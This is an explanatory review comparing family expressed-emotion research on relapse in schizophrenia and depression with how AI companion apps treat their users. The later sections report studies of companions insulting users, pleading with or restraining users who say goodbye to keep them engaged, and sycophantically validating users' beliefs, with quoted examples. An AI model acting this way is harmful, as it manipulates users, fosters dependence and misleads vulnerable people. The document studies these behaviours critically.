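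The evidence on bipolar disorder is more limited. Tong, Dye and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Expressed Emotion and Relapse of Bipolar Disorder*, found seven studies with 528 participants and could not pool the results. Two studies, both from India, compared families' current attitudes with relapses or hospital stays that had already happened, so they cannot show whether those attitudes predict relapse.

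The other five suggest a link with depressive episodes more than with manic ones. In one American study of 64 outpatients, those with high-rated relatives had 5.39 times the adjusted odds of another depressive episode within a year, but no significantly greater risk of mania. In a second American study, which followed 125 patients for two years, those with high-rated relatives did not relapse sooner, but their depression was more severe. In a British study of 81 patients, those who felt more criticised had higher odds of a hospital admission (adjusted odds ratio 3.33).

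Tong and colleagues name criticism and overinvolvement as the two components most strongly tied to relapse, but their own evidence hardly supports this for overinvolvement. The study of 125 patients found no significant effect of overinvolvement on relapse. The one that did find a link was a Japanese study of 12 patients. All the patients whose relatives rated high on overinvolvement relapsed, and none of those whose relatives rated low did. A split this clean in so small a group should be checked in a larger study.

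In a German trial from the same review, criticism predicted new depressive episodes among patients who received supportive therapy but not among those who received cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. The trial had only 76 participants, so the difference could be due to chance, but cognitive behavioural therapy may have taught patients to take harsh remarks less to heart. If so, the effect of criticism depends on how people deal with it, and the same words from an AI companion might affect two users quite differently.

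Research on care staff suggests that expressed emotion can matter even without a family tie. *Expressed emotion across cultures* describes British research from 1992 that rated staff in group homes and other long-term care settings for expressed emotion. In settings with high ratings, staff were less tolerant and more frustrated, and had inappropriate expectations of patients' progress. A follow-up study linked low-rated hostels with higher discharge rates. However, discharge is a different outcome from relapse, and staff still deal with residents in person.

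### Does the pattern hold across cultures?

In Ma and colleagues' review, 56% of families in Western countries rated high in expressed emotion, compared with 41% in Eastern countries. In a comparison of three cities, 23% of relatives in Chandigarh, in northern India, rated high, compared with 54% in Aarhus and London. Egyptian patients tolerated more criticism before relapsing than Western patients did, possibly because some of the criticism was a form of care. In China, patients in high-rated homes relapsed somewhat more often, but the difference was not significant. Japanese researchers expected low ratings because people in their culture tend not to display their emotions, but they rated 48% of households high.

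The pooled studies nevertheless found no clear cultural difference in the link with relapse. Ma and colleagues found that the link was not significantly weaker or stronger in Eastern countries, and Bebbington and Kuipers found it wherever the studies came from. Part of this consistency may come from the scoring. O'Driscoll and colleagues found that researchers had adjusted cut-offs and definitions to suit local norms, especially for overinvolvement, warmth and criticism, which made it difficult to compare the numbers meaningfully. For example, researchers who studied Mexican American families adapted the scales first, then rated only 11% of relatives high and found that expressed emotion was related to how patients fared.

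In a small study in Birmingham, England, researchers rated 20 British Pakistani, 20 British Sikh and 20 white families, each with a member who had schizophrenia. By the usual criteria, 80% of the Pakistani families, 45% of the white families and 30% of the Sikh families rated high. High ratings predicted relapse among the white patients but not in either Asian group. The most common overinvolvement score among Pakistani relatives was 4 out of 5, so ordinary family behaviour counted as excessive under the standard cut-off of 3. When the researchers raised the cut-off for the Pakistani families, the rating predicted relapse significantly better.

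They may well have been right to raise the threshold, since ratings were also higher among Pakistani families in a later survey of the general population. But they chose the new threshold after seeing the outcomes, as Vaughn and Leff had done, and they had only 20 families, so the better prediction needs to be confirmed in a new sample. Anyone rating a chatbot would have the same difficulty choosing a threshold, because there is no established norm for how much concern a companion should express, and users in Lahore and Los Angeles may want different amounts.

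### The failure at Northwick Park

The best-known negative result comes from *IV. Expressed Emotion and Relapse*, the fourth paper from a study of first episodes of schizophrenia based at Northwick Park Hospital in Harrow, north-west London. MacMillan, Gold and colleagues (1986) interviewed the relatives of 82 patients within six weeks of admission and followed the 77 patients who were later discharged until they relapsed or returned to hospital. Criticism was the only component of expressed emotion common enough to analyse.

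In this group, length of illness before admission and use of antipsychotic medication after discharge predicted relapse. Once MacMillan and colleagues accounted for both, neither criticism nor the amount of contact with relatives was related to outcome. They concluded that the components of expressed emotion were weak predictors at best, and unlikely to matter nearly as much as medication.

The study's patients also lived differently from those in the earlier London studies. Many lived alone, and most of those with families did not spend long hours with them. More critical relatives tended to have less contact with the patient, so few patients had both heavy criticism and heavy contact. That was the combination with the most relapses in Vaughn and Leff's table. The study was therefore a poor test of whether the combination is dangerous, though it is better evidence that it was uncommon among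 people newly diagnosed with schizophrenia.

First episodes might also differ from long-standing illness. Butzlaff and Hooley's results suggested they do, but Ma and colleagues, with more studies of recent illness, found no significant difference by length of illness. The Northwick Park paper is not in their reference list, perhaps because they excluded experimental studies and the study included a randomised drug trial. Bebbington and Kuipers cite it and still found a very strong association across their 25 studies.

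Mintz, Mintz and Goldstein (1987) objected to the statistical adjustment for length of untreated illness in *Expressed Emotion and Relapse in First Episodes of Schizophrenia*. They reanalysed the published data and disputed the claim that criticism had no bearing on the course of the illness. They considered several causal accounts of how expressed emotion relates to the length of untreated illness equally plausible. If a long untreated illness both wears out relatives and makes relapse more likely, MacMillan and colleagues were right to adjust for it. But if a hostile home delays treatment, say because nobody there will help the patient see a doctor, the adjustment removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

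## Does the climate cause relapse, or does illness create the climate?

There are three possible reasons why patients in critical homes relapse more often. Criticism may make them ill again. Severe illness may cause both the criticism and the relapse, in which case the criticism does no harm of its own. Or symptoms may provoke criticism that makes the symptoms worse.

Suppose Daniel's sister, from the earlier invented example, complains that he has the television on until four in the morning, and he relapses a month later. Her complaints may have contributed to the relapse by keeping him on edge. But sleeplessness is a common early sign of relapse, so she may have been reacting to an episode that had already begun. If he was staying up to avoid her and got worse as he lost sleep, both explanations are partly true.

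The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | After allowing for how ill the patient was | If treatment makes relatives less critical | If the patient recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criticism causes relapse | Criticism still predicts relapse | Fewer relapses | Criticism stays about the same |
| Illness causes both | Criticism no longer predicts relapse | No change in relapses | Criticism falls |
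| Each makes the other worse | Criticism still predicts relapse, but less strongly | Fewer relapses | Criticism falls |

### Allowing for how ill the patient was

In their 1976 study, Vaughn and Leff controlled for how disturbed the patient's behaviour had been before admission and found that the relative's rating still predicted relapse. This is evidence against the idea that criticism is only a sign of severe illness.

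This evidence is not conclusive, because a score for disturbed behaviour captures only part of how ill somebody is. A sister may notice small changes that a researcher's checklist misses, and become critical because of them. Most of the later studies that Ma and colleagues reviewed don't settle the question, because they did not explicitly assess other influences on relapse. The Northwick Park study did, and found no link between criticism and relapse after adjusting for them.

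Stopping medication could lead a patient both to quarrel with the family and to relapse, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Vaughn and Leff's combined figures, even among patients on medication, those who spent long hours with a critical relative relapsed more often. Ma and colleagues also cite research in which about half of patients relapsed despite taking their medication reliably.

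Researchers have also measured the emotional climate at home and teenagers' symptoms several times to see which changes first, using teenagers from the general population. In one study that relied on mothers' own reports, the teenagers' emotional and behavioural problems predicted the mothers' later expressed emotion, but not the reverse. Another study also included the teenagers' views of their mothers and found influence in both directions. These teenagers did not have schizophrenia, but the results show that a child's symptoms can change a parent's attitude, and that the answer may depend on whom researchers ask.

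Research on people caring for a relative with schizophrenia also suggests that the illness creates part of the tone. Carers were less critical when "negative" symptoms, such as apathy and withdrawal, made up more of the patient's illness. But they were more critical if they knew little about schizophrenia, or if they blamed those symptoms on the patient's personality. Treatment might change both how much carers know and what they blame.

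### Trials that changed the family

A randomised trial can test cause and effect better than these studies because it assigns treatment to families at random. The two groups should therefore be about equally ill at the start, so a difference in relapse would be hard to attribute to severity.

Julian Leff and four colleagues published such a trial in 1982. It had only 24 patients, all with schizophrenia and all living in close contact with relatives who rated high in expressed emotion. Half the families received routine care, and the others received an education programme about schizophrenia, sessions at home and a relatives' group. Over nine months, one of the 12 patients in the treated group relapsed (8%), compared with six of the 12 in the control group (50%).

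Leff explained the reasoning behind the treatment in *A New Treatment for Schizophrenia* (1993). The team had found that relatives were angry largely because they did not recognise difficult behaviour as part of the illness, so the treatment began by teaching relatives about it. This made them more optimistic, although some colleagues had feared it would make them despondent. At home, the therapists helped families solve everyday problems, reduce conflict and become less emotionally entangled with the patient. In three quarters of the families, negative emotions fell and the social distance between relatives and patients grew.

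Later trials found a smaller average benefit. *The Effect of Family Interventions on Relapse and Rehospitalization in Schizophrenia* (2004) pooled 25 studies from 1977 to 1997, after excluding 14 others for poor quality. Its abstract states that including relatives in treatment can reduce the relapse rate by 20 percent. This figure comes from a correlation of 0.20 between treatment and outcome in the 12 studies that compared family treatment with usual care. A standard way to present such a correlation assumes that half of all patients relapse, which gives relapse rates of 40% with treatment and 60% without. The 20 percent is the gap between these illustrative rates, not an observed fall in relapse. Leff's 1982 result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.46, more than twice the average.

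| Comparison | Correlation | Illustrative relapse rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family treatment against usual care | 0.20 | 40% against 60% |
| Family treatment lasting under three months, against usual care | 0.14 | 43% against 57% |
| Family treatment lasting nine months or more, against usual care | 0.30 | 35% against 65% |
| Treatment of both family and patient, against usual care | 0.18 | 41% against 59% |
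| Family treatment against psychosocial treatment of the patient | 0.01 | About equal |

The larger effect of long treatments would make sense if a home's climate takes months to change. However, the long and short treatments were tested in different trials, with different patients and methods. A therapist who sees a family for a year can also watch for early signs of relapse throughout that time, which might explain some of the difference.

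In *Treatment, expressed emotion and relapse in recent onset schizophrenic disorders* (1996), Linszen and colleagues found that adding behavioural family treatment to individual psychosocial treatment made no difference to relapse. They studied 76 patients during a year of outpatient care and randomly assigned half to receive both treatments. Only 16% of all the patients relapsed. Patients in families with low expressed emotion relapsed slightly more often with the family treatment, perhaps because the sessions put stress on homes that had been calm.

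This result is weaker evidence against a causal effect than it first appears. Parents in both groups had already attended an education programme while the patient was in hospital, so the trial tested whether more family treatment helped families who had already had some. There were only about a dozen relapses, so the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. Still, *Do Family Interventions Improve Outcomes in Early Psychosis* (Claxton, Onwumere and Fornells-Ambrojo, 2017) describes results for recent-onset illness as inconsistent, so family treatment may not work as well there as it does in long-standing illness.

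The largest synthesis is a 2022 network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including some that no trial has compared directly. It covers 90 trials of 11 kinds of family treatment, with more than 10,000 patients. PsychiatryOnline's *Family Interventions Benefit People With Schizophrenia* (2022) reports that nine of the 11 reduced relapse at 12 months compared with usual care. The exceptions were a treatment with only one or two teaching sessions and another focused on crisis planning. Basic education for families did best, with about 10% of patients relapsing, compared with 37% under usual care. Confidence in these comparisons ranged from moderate to very low.

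Cochrane's newer review, *Are interventions aimed at people with schizophrenia and their families more effective* (2024), includes 26 trials, but only four, with 229 patients, contributed to its estimate of relapse soon after treatment. The risk was about a third lower with family treatment (risk ratio 0.66, 95% interval 0.49 to 0.89). If 37% of patients relapsed under usual care, about 24% would relapse with treatment, a much smaller benefit than the network analysis found for family education. Families and patients probably knew which treatment they were getting, which may have affected how they behaved.

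The reviews disagree partly because they counted different trials. Cochrane included only trials that reported at least one outcome for patients and one for relatives. *Schizophrenia is a family matter* (Shaw, 2025) points out that this rule may have excluded relevant evidence. Cochrane's relapse figure also covers only the first month after treatment ended. Both reviews still favour family treatment, which would be surprising if families' behaviour could not affect relapse.

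### Why these trials don't isolate tone

Family treatment changes more than how relatives talk. *A systematic review of the international published literature relating to quality of institutional care* reports pooled results showing that it also improves relatives' understanding of schizophrenia and patients' use of medication. By one of its estimates, treating seven patients and their families leads one more patient to take medication as prescribed. Better use of medication could prevent relapses even if relatives stayed as critical as before. However, Cochrane was very uncertain whether family treatment improves medication use at all, so this explanation is possible but unconfirmed.

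Families in treatment also see more of the clinical team. Kim Mueser, a researcher at Boston University, told PsychiatryOnline that the trials succeeded partly because clinicians and families worked closely together, which makes it easier to monitor treatment. A mother with a nurse's phone number may get help for her son a week earlier, even if she speaks to him the same way as before. Leff's therapists also deliberately increased the distance between relatives and patients, so even that trial changed patients' exposure to their relatives as well as the relatives' tone.

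Surprisingly little evidence shows that the treatments reliably change expressed emotion. Ma and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which family education reduced criticism, hostility and overinvolvement, but another in which its effect on the overall rating was unclear. In the Cochrane review, treated relatives were 3.9 times as likely to move from a high rating to a low one. That estimate is based on two trials with 72 people and has a confidence interval of 1.11 to 13.71, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

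In the network analysis, about 16% of patients relapsed after a treatment designed to strengthen family relationships, compared with 10% after basic education. If a calmer tone were the main reason for the benefit, the relationship treatment should have done better. Teaching may also make relatives less critical, as Leff's team intended. But the 2004 meta-analysis found that treating the patient alone worked about as well as treating the family. That finding is an average of six studies that disagreed strongly, with three clearly favouring family treatment and two patient treatment.

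SPS's *Psychosocial and psychological interventions for relapse prevention in schizophrenia*, an NHS summary of another network meta-analysis, also lists cognitive behavioural therapy and education for patients among the treatments that reduced relapse at one year. These treatments might make patients less vulnerable to criticism or easier to live with, or they might work in ways unrelated to the home.

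A cleaner test would change the tone and keep medication, teaching and clinical contact the same. This would be very hard to do in a family, because researchers can't assign a mother to be critical. They could instead measure expressed emotion during treatment and check whether relapses fell mainly in families whose ratings had fallen first. Even this would leave some doubt, because a patient recovering for other reasons can also make a home calmer.

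### Vulnerability and stress

The trials make it likely that something in the family's situation affects relapse, but they do not show how. Hooley and Gotlib (2000), in *A diathesis-stress conceptualization of expressed emotion and clinical outcome*, propose an explanation based on an older idea in psychiatry. A person with a diathesis, or vulnerability to an illness, may stay well for years and become ill when enough stress is added. For a vulnerable patient, a critical or intrusive relative is one source of stress.

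Hooley and Gotlib apply the same reasoning to relatives. Living with somebody who is seriously ill is stressful, and some relatives are more prone than others to respond with criticism or overinvolvement, which in turn stresses the patient. This is how the illness and the relative's reaction could each make the other worse. The reasoning also accounts for patients who relapse in calm homes, since other stresses can have the same effect, and for the many ordinary families who rate high on criticism or overinvolvement without anybody becoming ill.

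On this account, the amount of criticism that causes harm varies between people. This fits well with Vaughn and Leff's finding that depressed patients relapsed at much lower levels of criticism than patients with schizophrenia. But the account could explain almost any result after the fact. If a patient relapses after mild criticism, one can say that the patient was very vulnerable. To test the account, researchers would need to measure vulnerability beforehand and use it to predict who will relapse.

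Brain imaging is one possible way to do that. In a 2005 experiment, Jill Hooley's research group scanned people's brains while they listened to recordings of their own mothers criticising and praising them. During the criticism, participants who had recovered from depression showed less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps regulate emotion, than participants who had never been depressed. The recovered participants were well when they were scanned, so the difference was not simply a symptom of current depression.

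This suggests that some people process criticism differently even when they are healthy. But the experiment was small and did not test whether the brain response led to relapse. The difference may have existed before the first depression and helped to cause it, or it may be a lasting effect of the illness. The experiment also used recordings of a mother's voice, and a person might respond very differently to the same words in a chat window.

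*Culturally adapting family interventions for people with schizophrenia in Indonesia* describes another hypothesis, in which relatives' emotional responses make patients more anxious and depressed and lower their self-esteem, and these changes keep the symptoms going. But according to the paper, it is still unclear how family treatments work and which parts are essential.

### Does the concept blame families?

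Relatives have long objected that research on expressed emotion blames them for the illness, as the theory of the "schizophrenogenic" mother did. Leff and Steven Hirsch reviewed the evidence for theories that families cause schizophrenia and found no substantial support for any of them. Leff replies to the relatives' objection that families do not cause schizophrenia, but may influence its course for better or worse once it appears.

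That reply answers only part of the complaint. A mother who is told that she did not cause her son's schizophrenia, but that her criticism may bring on his next relapse, could reasonably still feel blamed. The label "high expressed emotion" also sounds like a fault in her, although the rating partly reflects how hard her life with him has been. According to the 2004 meta-analysis, about two thirds of family carers feel considerably burdened. If illness and tone do make each other worse, it is unfair to say the relative caused the result.

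The treatments offer a better defence than the theory does because they help relatives. Cochrane is more confident that family treatment eases the burden on carers than that it prevents relapse. The finding on burden is based on eight trials with 563 people. Lisa Dixon, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, suggested to PsychiatryOnline that clinicians begin by asking patients what their family does that helps, as well as what doesn't.

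Responsibility is different with an AI companion because a company can choose and change how its product talks, while a mother does not choose the strain that makes her critical. A user's distress may still shape the companion's replies, so a bleak conversation alone would not show that the companion had made the user worse.

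## Which of these behaviours do AI companions show?

AI companions sometimes insult their users, and several popular ones often pressure or plead with users who try to leave. These behaviours resemble hostility and overinvolvement on the family scales. Researchers have studied ordinary criticism by AI companions much less, although in families it is the behaviour most firmly linked to relapse. Most of the evidence also comes from short excerpts or single exchanges, which can show that a behaviour occurs but not how much of it one person receives over months.

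### Criticism and hostility

The largest collection of hostile remarks comes from users' screenshots. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, gathered 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 Replika users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 of the excerpts by hand and GPT-4o coded the rest, using 13 categories of harmful reply. Four of the categories relate to expressed emotion. The study did not use the family scales, so the matches in the last column are rough.

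| Category | Excerpts | Example from Replika | Nearest family component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal abuse | 658 | "You're a failure" | Hostility |
| Disregard | 1,358 | "Your feelings? Nah, I'd rather not" | None; closer to a lack of warmth |
| Control | 639 | "I'll do anything to make you stay with me" | Overinvolvement |
| Manipulation | 365 | Jealousy when a user mentions human relationships | Partly overinvolvement |

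Most of the abuse that Zhang and colleagues quote attacks the user as a person, as in "You're worthless" and "You can't even get a girlfriend". If a relative said these things, they would count as hostility, and any hostility is enough for a high rating. The category also includes abuse of third parties, so fewer than 658 insults may have been aimed at users.

Milder criticism, the kind Brown set out to record in families, has no category of its own. If a companion told a user every evening that she is too sensitive and handles her job badly, few of those remarks would clearly fit any of the 13 categories.

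*From Reliance to Overreliance* describes one case that comes close. A woman talked to a companion called Gackt about trouble with her boyfriend, and it repeatedly traced the trouble to her own emotional patterns and urged her to change. She told it she felt blamed, but kept confiding in it and asking for its advice.

Zhang and colleagues found something harmful in 29% of the Replika excerpts and verbal abuse in about 2%, but users chose which excerpts to post, so these figures don't measure how often the app behaves badly. People who have pleasant chats may never take a screenshot, and nobody knows how many such chats there were. Some users also provoked the app on purpose. In one popular challenge, they gave Replika virtual weapons to see what it would do.

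The screenshots users choose to post may exaggerate hostility and understate mild, repetitive overinvolvement, because people are probably more likely to share an insult than a message like "I worried about you all day".

The coding adds some uncertainty too. The two researchers found harm in 23% of the 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts they coded by hand. The higher figure for the full set suggests that GPT-4o applied the labels more readily than they did. The software has also changed since Replika launched in 2017, when, as Scientific American points out, sophisticated language models were not available.

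A second collection gives a better idea of the usual tone. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations that users of several companion apps shared on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A typical excerpt had about five turns. An emotion classifier found less anger and disgust, and more joy and optimism, in the chatbots' messages than in the users'. People tend to post dramatic exchanges, so the everyday tone is probably even gentler.

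The chatbots' tone also followed the users' tone. Chatbots' replies to a user's first very angry message were angrier than their average reply. Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the abuse and chatbots play along, but their counts of harassment are less one-sided. They recorded when each side first sent a strongly harassing message. In the opening turn, 827 users and 679 chatbots did so, but over the first four turns combined, the totals were 1,947 for users and 2,339 for chatbots. Users also cropped the excerpts, which may therefore leave out earlier provocation by either side. Family researchers have a similar problem working out whether the patient or the relative made a home tense.

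### Pleading when a user says goodbye

The evidence for overinvolvement is better because researchers have tested for something like it directly. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, held 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. They started every conversation themselves, so their results give a rate, which a pile of screenshots cannot. (The abstract refers to "real farewells", but no real users took part in this audit.)

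On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies to a goodbye were manipulative, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, which shows that a companion can let a user leave without manipulation.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics in an experiment. They had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary farewell or a manipulative one, assigned at random. The table shows results from both the audit and the experiment. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

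| Tactic | Wording in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting it is too soon to go | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
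| Hinting at something the user will miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraining the user | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | Not tested |
| Ordinary farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | None | 16 seconds |

The average of 37.4% includes tactics that have little to do with overinvolvement, such as hinting at one more thing to say, which works much like a cliffhanger. The closest match to overinvolvement is a reply in which the companion claims to need the user or to be hurt that the user is leaving. On the five apps, such replies followed about 79 of 1,000 farewells, or 8%. Replies to about another 5% used language about restraining the user, which is also intrusive.

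De Freitas and colleagues talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. A possessive reply from one of these characters may come from the way somebody wrote it, rather than from a company's decision to keep users online. The researchers treat the replies as the apps' default behaviour because they appeared after only four exchanges. The cause would make little difference to a person who hears such replies every night, but it would affect who could fix the problem.

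How many manipulative replies a long-term user gets depends on how often they say goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, users did so 12% to 23% of the time. At the audit's 31% rate, someone who talks to Replika on 200 evenings would get about seven manipulative replies if they said goodbye on 12% of those evenings, and 62 if they always did. People who sent more messages were also more likely to say goodbye, so the most engaged users would probably get these replies most often. These estimates assume that the rate after four exchanges still holds after six months, which nobody has checked.

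In the experiment, the needy message was the least effective of the five. One person answered it with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Hinting at a secret kept people in the conversation longest because it made them curious. Other tactics got people to write more partly by making them angry, and guilt explained none of the effect. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

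The responses of people who have used a chatbot for 15 minutes may not predict those of people who have used one for a year. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually requires some closeness. Even so, 43% of the 250 participants who wrote back replied politely, rising to 54% among those who had received the needy message. One participant answered the chatbot's repeated pleas with "You have been more than enough" and told it to take care of itself.

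### Users who look after the companion

Some long-term users of Replika felt that it had needs and emotions of its own that they had to attend to. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) report this in *Too human and not human enough*, a study of 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health written between 2017 and 2021. They call it "role-taking" and consider it a feature of dependence on a human partner that other kinds of technology dependence lack. More posts described negative experiences than positive ones (218 against 144), but the researchers had searched for words such as "depressed" and "lonely", so these proportions don't describe Replika users in general.

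De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, offers an explanation called "caregiving-system capture". People have separate motives for seeking comfort and for giving it. A companion that seems distressed appeals to the motives for giving comfort, so a user who leaves loses a source of comfort and also abandons something that appears to need help. He suggests that older people who have lost family or pets, and adolescents, may be especially susceptible.

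His direct evidence is the farewell research, which only partly supports the idea. It shows that companions express need, but in the experiment this gave users only a weak reason to stay, and guilt had no measurable effect. He predicts that such appeals will work better on more attached users, but this still needs testing.

This kind of relationship also reverses the roles in the family studies, where the overinvolved person is the relative, who worries about the patient and makes sacrifices for them. A user who rearranges an evening because Replika seems lonely behaves like that relative. If the family research applies to this user at all, the findings on the burden of caring may be more relevant than those on relapse.

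*From Reliance to Overreliance* has the most detailed data on what users say. Its authors studied 114 transcripts that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, after removing transcripts that were only role-play. They looked for 14 user behaviours that might point to emotional overreliance, and separately for signs of harm connected with the AI:

| What the coders found | Count | Share |
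| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts with at least one sign of overreliance | 72 of 114 | 63% |
| User messages with such a sign | 1,243 of 12,726 | 10% |
| Transcripts with at least one sign of harm | 12 of 114 | 11% |

Telling the AI about a personal problem and treating it as a friend both count as signs, so the 63% figure does not mean that most of these people relied on a companion too much. According to the paper, no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm. Five transcripts accounted for 61% of the messages that contained a sign. The harms were mostly negative emotions and dependency.

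These counts describe users and what happened to them, not what the companions did. For instance, the study recorded 16 "exclusivity claims" in five transcripts, where users presented the AI as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable. The coders would not have counted a companion saying "Nobody understands you like I do". The case descriptions do mention some companions' conduct. One companion, playing a user's former girlfriend after a fictional breakup, kept seeking attention and reassurance.

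A user may feel guilty even if the companion never pleaded for more time. One woman told her companion that she felt really guilty for not making more time for it. According to the paper, it had just expressed continuous support and admiration. She may have felt she owed it something in return, as people do with a kind friend. To find out whether companions cause this guilt, researchers would have to code both sides of the conversation and check what came first.

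The transcripts also contain limited long-term use. Only 63 participants in the wider set of donations had usable timestamps, and half of their chat histories spanned about two and a half hours or less.

### Warmth, agreement and overinvolvement

Warmth is the hardest component to apply to AI companions. In the family studies, patients with warm relatives relapsed less often, which suggests that a warm companion could help. But the usual worry about companions is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, and the family scales have no rating for agreement.

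Suppose a user writes, "My sister forgot my birthday. I'm never speaking to her again." A companion might reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | Behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm sorry, that must have hurt. You told me last week how much she makes you laugh. Does she know you're upset?" | Warmth: sympathy and interest, without endorsing the decision |
| "You're completely right. She's selfish, and you're better off without her." | Sycophancy: agreement with whatever the user has decided |
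| "I'd never forget your birthday. I worry whenever you see her. You've got me now, so stay up and talk." | Overinvolvement: worry, intrusion and an attempt to take the sister's place |

Changing the user's message makes the differences clearer. If she had written that she had decided to forgive her sister, the sycophantic companion would have praised that decision instead, while the warm reply could have stayed much the same. If she had written that her sister was on her way to apologise, the overinvolved companion might have tried to keep her talking.

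A rater trained on families would probably approve of the warm reply and mark the third as overinvolved. The sycophantic reply would cause no alarm, because the criticism in it is aimed at the sister and the scales count only criticism of the patient. Praise can count towards overinvolvement in the five-minute speech sample but not in the Camberwell interview, so the same flattering replies from a companion could rate high by the first method and low by the second.

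In real systems, warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training chatbots to be more empathetic made them more likely to give incorrect information and validate users' incorrect beliefs. They trace sycophancy to a common training method in which people score a model's replies. People like having their views confirmed, so a model can learn to confirm them whether or not this helps.

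Agreement can even amount to criticism. Zhang and colleagues found several cases in which Replika affirmed users' self-defeating remarks, such as "I am a hot mess". A relative who agreed with that would be making a critical comment. If a depressed user says harsh things about herself every night, a companion that agrees might in effect be criticising her, even if it never starts the criticism and always sounds kind.

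### Where the comparison with a family breaks down

Relatives often become critical because living with someone who is severely ill wears them out, and a chatbot cannot get worn out. In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues report on a workshop where 13 researchers discussed this difference. A friend who hears the same complaint for long enough eventually pushes back, while a chatbot stays patient. This weakens the comparison with relatives, because a companion is less likely than a relative to become more critical as a person gets worse. Cause and effect are still hard to separate, though, because an angry user tends to get angrier replies.

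The user also chose the companion and can shape it, which further weakens the comparison. Some people pick a jealous character because they enjoy the drama, and they may not be hurt by its reproaches. According to Dohnány and colleagues, chatbots also back down too readily when challenged, so a user who objects to a critical remark will often get a retraction. The relatives in the London studies probably backed down less often.

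Choice may mean less once a user is attached. De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. They also expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology in the survey. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Some Replika users may therefore need their companion's approval so much that its criticism hurts, while most people who ask ChatGPT for advice probably do not.

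Constant availability might strengthen the comparison, because a companion, unlike a relative, can answer at any hour. Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of Replika posts, told Scientific American that round-the-clock validation carries a serious risk of dependency. In the family studies, more contact was associated with more relapse in critical homes and less in calm ones. If the same holds for companions, availability would increase the effect of the climate the companion creates, whether good or bad.

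A companion that stores months of confidences could bring up an old failure at any time, or could use what it knows to avoid a sore subject. Many current companions, however, remember too little. Cheong and colleagues describe users who are frustrated when a chatbot "forgets" its past self and who try to restore it with elaborate prompts. A companion whose personality changes with each update may not have a stable conversational climate to measure.

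The family studies measured relapse, but most users of AI companions are not recovering from a psychiatric illness, and those who have never had one cannot relapse. This difference weakens the comparison more than any other.

Some users do resemble the patients, however. Chu and colleagues mapped which Reddit forums shared members with forums about AI companions. Mental health forums accounted for 41% of the links, and forums about human relationships for 25%. People who post on Reddit may differ from other users, and joining a mental health forum is not a diagnosis. But many people in Laestadius's study had turned to Replika because of depression, anxiety or loneliness. The family findings are a better guide for users with recurrent depression than for the average user.

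## What happens to users over weeks and months?

In several trials lasting up to four weeks, researchers randomly assigned how a chatbot talked to people. The chatbot's manner affected how attached people felt to it and, in one trial, how satisfied they were with their social lives, but it had no detectable effect on their mental health. Studies that followed people for a year have linked more chatbot use to more loneliness or lower well-being. However, participants in those studies chose how much to use a chatbot, and nobody rated how the chatbots talked to them.

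### Trials that set the chatbot's manner

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or any topic they liked. The study measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot, as described in a sister paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

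Neither assignment had a significant effect on these outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they used. This could be a dose effect, or people may talk to a chatbot more because they are already lonely. Randomisation can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not assign the hours. Vaughn and Leff's hours of contact have the same weakness.

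The null result has limits too. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how using it compares with not using it. A more engaging voice is also a mild change of manner, very different from criticism or pleading. Each of the nine combinations of voice and topic had about 109 people, so the trial could have missed small effects. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran the trial jointly with MIT, though the team had registered its questions in advance.

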